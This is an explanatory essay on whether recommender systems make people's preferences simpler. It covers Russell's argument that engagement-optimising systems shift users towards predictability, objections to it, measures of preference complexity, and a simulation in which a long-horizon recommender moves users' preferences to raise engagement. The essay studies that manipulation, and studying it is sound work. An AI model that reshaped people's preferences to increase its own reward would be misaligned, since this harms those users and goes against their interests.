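# Whether AI recommenders make human preferences simpler over time

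## The claim that recommenders simplify what people want

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or buy. Recommenders order the posts in a social media feed, the videos on YouTube's home page and the products on Amazon. Some AI researchers think that people who keep using recommenders come to want fewer, plainer and more predictable things. The best-known source of the idea is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) describes content-selection algorithms that get more clicks by changing their users. Nobody can directly observe what people want, and most of the available evidence is about what they do.

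### How a recommender learns

Large recommenders differ in detail but share a basic plan, which Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together from company blogs, employees' papers and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove forbidden items. A fast, rough model then cuts what may be millions of items down to 500 or so, and a slower, more accurate model gives each of those a score. The core of the score is a weighted sum:

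score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Engagement means actions like clicking, commenting on, sharing or lingering on a post. Models trained on past engagement estimate the probability of each action. A last step often reorders the top of the list of recommendations, for instance to stop one topic or author from filling it.

That account still fits the code that X (2026) released in May for its "For You" feed. A neural network uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict fifteen actions for each candidate post. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, and a separate component lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly.

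Platforms presumably care more about advertising revenue or whether people come back next month than about any single click. But nobody has a good way to connect such goals to deciding which post to show at a given moment, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. Most platforms predict engagement because it gives the system feedback on every post it shows.

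This way of learning creates a feedback loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how people's choices train the recommender, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training. Many algorithms ignore this influence, even though it may change the tastes they are meant to measure. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the example of matrix factorisation, a standard method that fills in a table of users' ratings as if the true ratings never changed.

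The loop also makes a recommender's success hard to interpret. If its predictions improve after a year of retraining, it may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed for reasons of their own, or it may have led them to behave in ways that score well. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that these cases are difficult to tell apart. Telling them apart is even harder for outside researchers because the data they can get, Pedreschi and colleagues note, typically record what people chose but not what the recommender had shown them beforehand.

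### Myopic and long-horizon systems

Whether changing people can increase a recommender's reward depends on how far ahead its objective counts rewards. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes the usual way to frame recommendation as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The user and their history are the state, the recommended item is the action, the user's response is the reward, and the recommendation's effect on the user is the transition to the next state. A myopic recommender picks the item with the highest expected immediate reward. A long-horizon recommender maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, so its choices also depend on how each recommendation changes the user's later responses.

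Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he saw them. The first conspiracy item scores −100 because Bob still dislikes them, and every later one scores +100. The running total goes −100, 0, +100, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist produces a net gain only from the third item onward. A myopic system would never show him the first item, because it counts only the immediate loss.

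A recommender with a short horizon can still cause harm. In the same paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click today but loses the user's trust tomorrow, so only the myopic system shows it, not the far-sighted one.

Three Google researchers, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), wrote that most practical recommenders of any importance were myopic. Practice has since been moving toward longer-term goals. *RecoMind* (2025) reports growing interest in using reinforcement learning for this, but also the cost and risk of converting a working production system. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a method now running on Pinterest's home feed, search and notifications. It credits a recommendation with the saves and downloads that follow it later in the session. The method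 uses these as a proxy for its real target, whether the person returns, because returns are rare, delayed and hard to trace to any one recommendation.

Both papers present the longer horizon partly as a remedy for narrowness, on the grounds that chasing immediate clicks can make feeds repetitive. On Russell's reasoning, the longer horizon creates the problem, because a system benefits from changing its users only if it counts later rewards. The two views are compatible, since the engineers are worried about what the system shows and Russell about what people end up wanting.

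The label "myopic" can also mislead, because a system that doesn't plan ahead can still learn to act as if it did. Suppose a system picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. That total depends partly on what the system will recommend afterwards. The company deploys the system, retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions, and deploys it again. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process converges on the same policy that a long-horizon system would find. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and the final reordering of recommendations interferes. When they wrote, it was unknown how much these problems weaken the effect in practice.

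### Russell's argument

Russell thinks the solution for a system rewarded for clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on. Each slot in a feed holds one item. If the system can find a video that one person will click with probability 0.9, but can do no better than 0.3 for another, the first person yields three times as many clicks per slot. The platform therefore gains by making the second person more predictable, even if neither person enjoys the result any more than before.

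Russell then adds an empirical premise, that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. He concludes that the algorithm will push people towards extremes, even though no programmer told it to. In a 2022 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell emphasised repetition, saying that hundreds of small nudges a day, over many days, can greatly change someone's beliefs and preferences.

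This mechanism requires that feeds can make people more predictable and that training is sensitive enough to pick up the resulting gain, but the system doesn't need to understand minds. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, explicitly ties the incentive to long-horizon training and explores it with simulated users.

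### Freitas-Groff's challenge

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted Russell's passage and asked whether this was already happening. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but questioned how large the effect would be. Making people more predictable is hard, so whatever an algorithm gained from it might be too small to notice amid noise and the much larger gain from serving the tastes people already have.

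Freitas-Groff argued in a reply to the commenter Ozzie Gooen that an algorithm can change someone only by recommending many videos over a long period or by finding a single video that leads the person to watch many more. Freitas-Groff thought the second was unlikely. If the algorithm recommends many videos, it is rewarded for each click, and those direct rewards should be much larger than any later reward from the person's changed behaviour.

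Noise seems the weaker half of this objection, since a platform with hundreds of millions of users can average much of it away. Having more users does not remove the other half, the comparison between the gain from shifting tastes and the gain from serving existing ones. Still, an optimiser can get both gains, and once it has served existing tastes about as well as it can, a small extra gain from shifting them might begin to matter. The objective of a truly myopic system does not include that later gain.

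Freitas-Groff also distinguished preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click reliably on its later videos, so an algorithm can get more reliable clicks by introducing such channels. But this person may want the same things as before and just know one more place to find them. Gooen replied that the line between the two is thin, and asked whether a disagreement about abortion would be about preferences or information. His point seems right for politics, where beliefs and wants are hard to separate, but it is less of a problem for songs or cookery videos.

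In the same discussion, the commenter reallyeli proposed a simpler explanation, that a click-maximising algorithm shows people extreme political content because they click on it. On this account, people may well become more extreme as a result and click on more of it, but predictability plays no part in what the algorithm learns. To separate the two explanations, reallyeli suggested asking whether training would still produce the same recommender if extreme content did not make people more predictable. If so, Russell's mechanism isn't needed to explain the recommender. Reallyeli guessed that training would produce the same recommender, and Freitas-Groff also leaned towards the simpler explanation.

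Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe a similar process that can happen without anyone intending it. Popular items get recommended more and so become more popular, and people tend to like what they see often. A narrow selection also makes users more predictable, which benefits the system's owner.

### Choices and preferences

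Freitas-Groff sketched an experiment in which researchers would give one group a recommender and another group none, then place both in the same environment and see whether the first group had become more predictable. The common environment makes this a test of preferences. A preference disposes a person to choose some options over others, and it has shifted if the person would now choose differently from the same options with the same information. Freitas-Groff conceded that the design equalises the options but not the information, because the first group will have learned things from the recommender.

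Researchers infer preferences from what people choose (revealed preferences) or from what they say when asked (stated preferences). The two often differ. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines someone talking at length about their refined taste in music while a friend opens that person's Spotify account and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with inferring what people want from either their stated preferences or their choices, such as a listening record. People misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway them. When they choose, they have limited time and knowledge, and they make mistakes. An observer also cannot work out both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it without assuming something about one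 of the two. Recommenders still rely on choices because ratings predict behaviour less well. But people online often do things they later regret, according to work summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Choices can therefore change a lot while preferences stay the same. This is clearest when the available options change. If a feed stops showing documentaries, people will watch fewer of them, even those who would pick one from a full catalogue. New information can also change choices without changing preferences, as in the example of the new channel. Habit is harder to classify. Someone who lets the next video play has not compared it with anything, and might choose just as they did a year ago if they stopped to look at a list. But Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly enough to include automatic likes and dislikes, so by their definition an ingrained habit may already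 be a changed preference. They also hold that behaviour and preferences influence each other, and that behaviour often changes first.

People's tastes also change without recommenders, as they grow older, make new friends and get tired of things. A before-and-after comparison is therefore not enough to isolate a recommender's effect. A study also needs a baseline for how preferences would have changed under other conditions, such as random recommendations or none.

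### The links in the claim

With these distinctions in place, the claim breaks into parts that researchers can test separately.

1. Recommendations change what people consume. A comparison of consumption with and without the recommender, or under two different recommenders, can show this.
2. Consumption changes what people want. Here the test has to offer people the same options, with the same information, after different histories of consumption.
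3. The change is towards simplicity. A listener who drops jazz for metal has changed direction and may have lost no complexity at all, so this link needs a stated measure of complexity.
4. The change lasts or accumulates. It has to survive a different feed, or grow with continued use.
5. The system is optimised to cause the change. Only the strong version of the claim, Russell's, needs this.

A platform could narrow what people watch for years without changing what they want. If so, they would return to their old range soon after the feed widened. Recommenders could also simplify tastes lastingly as a by-product of popularity and repetition. The weaker claim would then be true, but Russell's diagnosis would be mistaken. The remedy would also differ, because shortening a system's horizon would not remove a side effect that short-horizon systems also produce.

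Russell's own word is "predictable", so inferring that preferences become simpler needs particular care. How predictable someone is depends partly on the model making the predictions. Someone with varied tastes can be easy to predict if, for example, they play a different composer each day of the week, always in the same order. But if someone tosses a coin every morning to choose between the same two songs, even the best recommender will be wrong half the time, although their tastes are narrow.

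## What it means for a preference to be complex

There is no standard measure of how complex a preference is. Its complexity ought to lie in the rule that connects options to choices, although the easiest things to measure are properties of a consumption record, such as how many genres it covers and how evenly. Economists and computer scientists have several ways to measure the complexity of such rules, and the same person's preferences can be complex by one measure and simple by another.

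It also matters which preferences a study measures. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered: people have preferences for particular actions, goals that those actions serve, and longer-term commitments, including to being a certain kind of person. The layers can change separately. Someone learning Spanish might replace novels, films and radio with a single daily podcast, narrowing the range of material they want without changing their goal. Studies of recommenders mostly measure choices among items, which belong to the first layer.

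### Breadth of consumption

Suppose someone plays eight podcast episodes: four comedy, two news, one sport and one true crime. Shannon entropy measures how evenly such choices spread over categories:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of choices in each category. Comedy contributes 1/2 × ln 2, or about 0.35, and news contributes 1/4 × ln 4, also about 0.35. Sport and true crime each contribute 1/8 × ln 8, or about 0.26. The total is about 1.21. It would be zero if all eight episodes were comedy, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if each category had two episodes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) applied this formula to listeners in a Spotify trial, using thirteen podcast categories.

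Entropy is awkward to compare across studies. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but its entropy is only a third higher (2.77 against 2.08). The effective number of categories, calculated as the exponential of entropy, exp(H), is 8 for the first community and 16 for the second. For the podcast listener it is about 3.4. The conversion matters because two listeners who each lose half their range can show different percentage falls in entropy. Going from 16 effective categories to 8 lowers entropy by 25%, while going from 4 to 2 lowers it by 50%.

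Other effective numbers give different weight to rare categories. The plain count of categories ignores their shares, while 1/Σp² gives extra weight to the common ones. The podcast listener scores 4 on the plain count, 3.4 on exp(H) and 2.9 on 1/Σp². A second listener who divides their time equally among three categories scores 3 on all of them. So the first listener's consumption is broader than the second's by the plain count and exp(H), but narrower by 1/Σp².

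Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated shopping and music listening and measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄)

In this formula, wᵢ is the number of times a person consumed item i, d is the number of different items they consumed, and w̄ is the average of the wᵢ. The podcast listener's counts of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.31. A higher value means more uneven consumption, which researchers usually interpret as less diverse.

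The sum covers only what the person has consumed at least once, so dropping categories can lower the Gini coefficient. If the podcast listener gives up sport and true crime, the remaining counts of 4 and 2 give a Gini of 0.17. That looks like an increase in diversity, although the number of categories has halved and entropy has fallen from 1.21 to 0.64. The Gini is also zero both for someone who plays one song a hundred times and for someone who plays a hundred songs once each. An individual Gini coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of different items.

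Neither entropy nor the Gini coefficient reflects how different the categories are from one another. For both of them, bebop is as far from hard bop as it is from death metal. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, uses "disparity" for this missing component, alongside the number of types (variety) and the evenness of their shares (balance). The usual remedy is to average the content distance between pairs of items:

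Δ = Σ (distance between i and j) × pᵢ × pⱼ

But an average over pairs loses information too. Three playlists might have three singers each, with any two playlists sharing exactly one singer. There are seven singers in total if all three playlists share the same one and six if each pair shares a different one, but the average distance between playlists is the same in both cases.

Accounting for overlap between categories can reverse a trend in diversity. In US census data, van Dam found that the effective number of industries grew from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960. But a measure that discounts the overlap between industries employing people in the same occupations shows diversity falling from 1900 onward. A feed could likewise offer more and more genres that sound increasingly alike.

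### Attributes and how they combine

The simplest measure of a choice rule's complexity is the number of attributes needed to predict what someone will pick. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined which emails people wanted AI help with. The effort an email required mattered most in every group of users, and its urgency hardly mattered, so a model that used effort alone would predict their choices fairly well. Asking people would not have revealed this. Among users least comfortable with AI, the preferences they stated and the preferences their choices revealed had a correlation of −0.55.

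Recommenders usually infer attributes without naming them. *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data* (2021) explains how matrix factorisation does this by approximating the large table of users' preferences with the product of two smaller tables. Each user and each item gets r numbers, and the model predicts a preference by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adding the results. The smallest r that reproduces the table exactly is its rank, and a low rank means a few factors account for people's tastes.

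With real data, the number of dimensions depends on where the researcher stops adding them. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (2025) used about 20 for two sets of ratings, because further dimensions added little. For political opinions on Twitter, *Other Topics You May Also Agree or Disagree* (2017) found that errors were still shrinking at 500 dimensions, but used 100. A single dimension, such as a left–right axis, did poorly.

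Rank has a more serious limitation as a measure of simplification because it describes a population. One person's row of the table has rank one however intricate their taste. If everybody adopted the same intricate taste, the table's rank would drop to one, even though each person's preferences would be intricate. The measure in *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) has the same limitation. The paper uses the numbers of user types and item types to "parameterize the complexity of the user preferences", and the number of user types falls when people become more alike.

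A preference that depends on only a few attributes can also be complex if it combines them in a complicated way. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes each item by a few features and gives each user their own function of those features, which can take almost any shape. One way a preference becomes complicated is through interactions between attributes. If a listener loves trumpets in ballads but can't stand them in fast songs, no single weight for "trumpet" will predict their choices.

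*Unstructuring User Preferences* (2012) gives a sense of how many interactions there could be. With n yes-or-no attributes, a term can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That makes 3ⁿ − 1 terms, enough to represent any ordering of the options. Three attributes allow 26 terms and ten allow 59,048. Most people presumably use a tiny fraction of these, and the number they use is a reasonable measure of complexity. Context adds more attributes, since what someone wants to hear may depend on the time of day and who they are with.

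### How many orderings

Adding a third option can reverse a person's choice between two others. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, borrow the example of a diner who picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining both choices requires two rankings of the dishes, one for menus with frog's legs, which may be a sign of a good kitchen, and one for menus without them.

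One measure of a preference's complexity is the smallest number of rankings needed so that each choice is the top available option in at least one of them. A perfectly consistent person's choices need only one ranking, however elaborate it is. For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough, and when N is large, nearly every possible pattern of choices needs that many.

Some simple habits score high on this measure. Explaining the choices of someone who always orders the second-cheapest of N wines takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, so four for a list of sixteen. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale takes more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude, and suggest that this voter is balancing two opposed rankings at once. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies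 models of this kind, in which several utility functions jointly determine each choice.

### The shortest description

Another family of measures uses the length of a preference's description. "Always take the second-cheapest" is simple by this standard because it is a short sentence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains, but the constant may be large compared with the length of a rule about music. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers fix a language and look for the shortest description they can find in it. According to *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity* (2022), this gives an upper bound that depends on the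 biases of the chosen language. For example, a preference for following the chart has a shorter description in a language that has a word for "chart position".

The practical version is minimum description length, which selects the rule with the smallest total of

length of the rule + length of the choices, given the rule

Suppose someone makes 100 choices that fall equally into four genres. Listing the genres takes two bits each, 200 in all. If the person always plays the number-one song, a rule of perhaps 40 bits reproduces the list exactly for anyone who has the charts. (Kolmogorov complexity has a conditional form for this, in which, as *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* puts it, the program gets some information "for free".)

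Only the length of the rule measures the complexity of the preference. The extra length needed to describe the choices once the rule is known mostly reflects randomness, and counting it can make a simple preference look complex. For example, tossing a coin each day to choose between two songs is a rule of a few words, but it produces a list that no program can shorten much. *Information theory and learning* notes that Kolmogorov complexity is closer to the everyday idea of randomness than to that of complexity. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) avoids this problem by applying the measure to the utility function, looking for the simplest one that describes the behaviour well.

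Minimum description length also favours simpler rules when data are scarce. If a rule with interactions takes 60 more bits to describe than one without, but saves half a bit on each choice, it gives a shorter total description only after 120 choices. With 50 choices per person, the method would select the simpler rule even for people whose tastes do have interactions.

### Predictability

Russell's argument concerns predictability, and the natural measure for that is conditional entropy, the randomness left in a person's choice once the options and context are known:

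H(choice | options) = −Σ P(options) Σ P(choice | options) ln P(choice | options)

It is zero for anyone who always makes the same choice from the same options, however varied their choices are.

Predictability can rise without any change in what someone likes best. Barlacchi and colleagues simulate choices made without a recommender with a softmax rule, a common model of noisy choice:

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τ)

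V is how much the person values an item, and τ, the "temperature", sets how random their choices are. If two items are valued at 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. Their ranking of the two items has not changed or become simpler. Dividing the temperature by five has the same effect on choices as multiplying every value by five, so we can't tell from the choices whether someone has become more consistent or has come to care more.

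### A chart follower and a jazz listener

Two imaginary listeners show how far the measures can diverge. The first always plays the number-one song on the chart, and over a year those songs happen to divide equally among pop, hip-hop, country and rock. The second plays only jazz, and chooses by performer, year and label together. For example, they want a certain saxophonist only on records from before 1965, unless one particular label released them.

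| Measure | Chart follower | Jazz listener |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over genres | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0 |
| Effective number of genres | 4 | 1 |
| Attributes needed | 1 | 3 |
| Interactions | none | several |
| Length of the rule | one line | much longer |
| Orderings of songs, by title alone | more than one | one |
| Randomness left, given the options and the chart | 0 | 0 |

The chart follower's preferences are more complex than the jazz listener's when measured by breadth of consumption, but simpler when measured by the number of attributes, their interactions or the length of the rule. It also takes more orderings to explain the chart follower's choices, because the chart follower prefers one song to another in March and reverses that preference in April, while the jazz listener's ranking never changes. This last result depends on how the researcher describes the songs. If each song's description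 includes its chart position, a single ordering explains everything the chart follower does.

Suppose the jazz listener joins a streaming service and gradually becomes a chart follower. Their genre entropy rises from zero to 1.39, so researchers measuring breadth would conclude that the service had diversified their listening. Yet their preference has become simpler in the sense that seems closest to the worry about "plainer" wants. If a chart follower came to love jazz instead, the researchers would find narrower listening even though the preference had become more complex. Breadth is still a usable proxy when there is reason to think that people still choose in much the same way, but researchers would need to check this.

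### What choices leave open

Most measures of the rule assume that someone's choices reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how strong this assumption is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

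In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Either explanation fits her call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. Choosing the simplest explanation, meaning the simplest pair of planner and reward, does not identify the right reward either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations come close to the minimum possible Kolmogorov complexity: that the person wants nothing and just acts that way, that they want to do exactly what they do and do it perfectly, and that they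 want to do anything but what they do and fail every time. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back. More data would not help, because the result already assumes that the observer can predict the person perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less convincingly, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They cite the number and detail of human biases and disagreement between cultures about what is rational. This evidence shows that an account of human wants would be long, but not that something shorter could generate the same behaviour. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, the absurd ones would be nearly as short, so simplicity would still give little reason to choose between them.

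The mirror-image problem is harmless for a measure of complexity, because a reward function and its reverse take about equally long to describe. The absurd explanations are a bigger problem, because the same choices are compatible with a reward function of almost no complexity (the person wants nothing) and with one that contains every detail of what the person does. Researchers therefore can't infer anything about the complexity of a preference from choices until they assume something about how people turn wants into choices.

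The assumption matters most in comparisons over time. Suppose that after a year on a platform, someone's choices fit a shorter rule than before. The person may want simpler things, or they may have stopped paying attention, which would be a change in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which a machine alters what a person does. Two explanations fit everything the person does: either their reward function is different in the altered situation and they pursue it rationally, or it is unchanged and the machine has overridden it.

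Researchers can at least state their assumption and use the same one for every group. They can also vary conditions that should affect the planner but not the reward. If the shorter rule disappears when people have a minute to choose instead of a second, inattention is the better explanation. The theorem still applies, because this test assumes that extra time doesn't change what people want, but that is easier to defend than assuming that people choose perfectly.

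### Samples, categories and populations

Even breadth, the easiest thing to measure, is subject to error. For example, entropy comes out too low in small samples. Someone who likes two categories equally has a true entropy of 0.69. If a researcher observes only two plays, half the time both will fall in the same category and the estimate will be zero. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true figure.

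*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) describes a standard correction that adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the entropy estimate for K categories and N choices. With thirteen categories, the correction is 0.06 for 100 choices and 0.6 for ten, but with only ten choices the formula itself is unreliable. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that the uncorrected estimate is reliable only when choices far outnumber categories.

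The error can be large enough to affect conclusions. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly the grammatical gender of nouns is associated with the adjectives people use for them. A better estimator reduced the estimated association by nearly half in most of the languages, although it remained statistically significant in five of seven.

Entropy is also harder to interpret in studies of recommenders because a recommender may change how much people consume. Someone who plays one episode in one category always has an entropy of zero, so a recommender that persuades many people to try one episode lowers the average entropy among listeners. If it gets existing listeners to play more, measured entropy can go up even if their tastes stay the same. Comparing the same number of choices from each person removes most of this problem.

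The choice of categories can also make entropy misleading. Jost shows that splitting every category into two equal halves doubles the effective number of categories, which adds 0.69 to entropy. If a service relabels the jazz listener's records as bebop, cool jazz, hard bop and fusion in equal parts, the listener's entropy rises from zero to 1.39, the same as the chart follower's. Tags can have a similar effect. Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among a podcast's category tags, so a single episode with two tags produces an entropy of 0.69. A result is more trustworthy if it holds when the categories are drawn at several levels of detail.

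Finally, individual diversity can move in the opposite direction from collective diversity. Holtz and colleagues imagine four users and four items, A to D. At first each user consumes a different item. Then a recommender leads all four to consume A and B. Each person's effective number of items has risen from one to two, while the population's has fallen from four to two. Jost shows how the figures fit together:

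individual diversity × diversity between people = collective diversity

In the example, this is 1 × 4 = 4 before and 2 × 1 = 2 after. Individual diversity is the exponential of people's average entropy. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) makes the same separation with variances. It compares how widely each person's consumption spreads around their own average with how much those averages differ between people. Barlacchi and colleagues measure the overlap between two people directly with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one of them has consumed. In the example, it rises from 0 to 1.

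The claim that recommenders simplify what people want is about individuals. If everyone in a population comes to like the same things, the population may be worse off for other reasons, but each person could still have richer tastes than before.

### What a study would have to measure

Researchers could test for preference simplification by extending the experiment that Freitas-Groff sketched. They would randomly assign people to a recommender or a baseline, then have both groups choose in the same environment. The sets of options should vary the attributes independently, for example by including chart hits in unfamiliar genres and obscure records by favourite performers. Otherwise, someone who follows the charts and someone who loves pop would make the same choices. Researchers should also repeat some sets to measure how consistent each person is.

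The researchers would then fit rules of increasing complexity to each person's choices, using the same number of choices for everyone, and check the rules on choices they had set aside. The result would count as simplification if a rule with fewer attributes, fewer interactions or a shorter description was enough to predict the recommender group's choices as well as the consistency of those choices allows. The researchers should choose the measure of complexity in advance, because with so many available, at least one will probably change. If people's choices only became more or less random, the accuracy of the best rule would change, but its complexity need not. Running a version of the test with unlimited time would help rule out inattention, and repeating the test some weeks after people stopped using the recommender would show whether the change lasts.

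Such a study might need hundreds of choices per person to detect interactions, more than most volunteers will sit through. Pooling everyone in a group would require fewer choices from each person, but it would again confuse individuals with populations, because many people with different simple tastes can look like one person with a complicated taste.

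## A simulated recommender that shifts its users' preferences

In 2022, Carroll, Russell and colleagues tested Russell's argument on simulated users. They could read each user's preferences at any moment, which nobody can do with real people, so they could train different recommenders on the same users and compare the users' final preferences.

### How the simulated users choose and change

The simulation represents both preferences and items as arrows of length one on a plane. A direction between 0 and 360 degrees therefore stands for a kind of content. (In their slides, Carroll and colleagues illustrate the idea with a scale from sensationalised news to dry journalism.) The engagement a user gets from an item depends on the angle between the two arrows:

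engagement = u · x = cos(angle between preference u and item x)

An item that points the same way as the user's preference scores 1, an item at a right angle scores 0, and an item pointing the opposite way scores −1.

At each step the recommender fills a slate, which is a feed with certain proportions of 36 kinds of content. The user picks one item by a logit rule:

P(x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u · x)

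This is the softmax rule again, with β in place of 1/τ, so a higher β makes choices less random. β depends on where the user's preference points, which the recommender can exploit. It peaks at 1 at 80 degrees and at 4 at 270 degrees. Given a slate with equal amounts of every kind of content, a user at 80 degrees would average about 0.45 in engagement per choice, while a user at 270 degrees would average about 0.86, only because users there pick poor matches less often. Their choices would also spread over an effective 13 kinds of content instead of 29.

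All the users start at around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. Their preferences then change in a way that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences, and that when they evaluate future outcomes, they give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have.

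Carroll and colleagues add expectations about the feed. Their users guess what they will see next from what they see now, and overestimate how much of it will be more of the same. They cube the share of each kind of content, so if one kind is twice as common as another today, they expect it to be eight times as common tomorrow. They then rate each possible new preference u′:

value of u′ = 0.9 × (expected engagement judged by the current preference) + 0.1 × (expected engagement judged by u′)

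Users move to new preferences partly at random, but are more likely to move to those with high values. They tend to drift towards preferences that suit the feed they expect, so a recommender can shift their preferences by changing what it shows.

### What the recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One, the myopic system, gave no weight to future engagement, while the other, the long-horizon system, discounted it by only 1% per step. The long-horizon system averaged 7.49 in total engagement per user, 31% more than the myopic system's 5.71. But when the researchers judged the same choices by the preferences users had started with, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the myopic system 1.99.

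The long-horizon system got its extra engagement by moving users' preferences far from where they began and concentrating them around the higher peak. An item at 270 degrees scores −0.77 for someone whose preference points to 130 degrees, so users whose preferences had moved to 270 degrees were choosing items they would originally have disliked. The total of about zero presumably averages these choices with earlier ones that still suited them.

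The myopic system was not rewarded for users' later behaviour, so it had no incentive to shift their preferences. It still pushed them in the same direction, though much less strongly, because the simulated users move towards whatever their feed favours.

### Safe shifts and the penalised system

Carroll and colleagues listed some paths that preferences could take without much cause for alarm, called these "safe shifts", and penalised departures from them. They did not try to define which changes in preference are good.

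The cruder of the paper's two definitions of a safe shift is no change at all, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. The other uses what the paper calls natural preference shifts, the changes that would occur if the recommender filled its slates at random. The paper's ideal baseline would be how someone's tastes would develop if that person could survey all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the paper uses random recommendations as an approximation.

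To measure how far a recommender has departed from a safe shift, they take the items users chose under that recommender and judge them twice:

D = Σ (engagement judged by actual preferences − engagement judged by safe preferences)

If E is total engagement, E₀ is the same choices judged by initial preferences, and Eᵣ is the same choices judged by preferences under random recommendations, then a recommender with two penalties maximises

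E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eᵣ)

Setting both penalties to one third turns this into (E + E₀ + Eᵣ)/3, which matches the equal weights that Carroll and colleagues used.

| System | Engagement (E) | Judged by initial preferences (E₀) | Judged by preferences under random recommendations (Eᵣ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
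| Penalised long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalised long-horizon system kept users much closer to both baselines. It got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised system, and less than even the ordinary myopic one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would probably disagree. They also add up the three scores as a rough measure of "true value", which gives the penalised system 16.05 and the unpenalised one 6.33. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly that sum.

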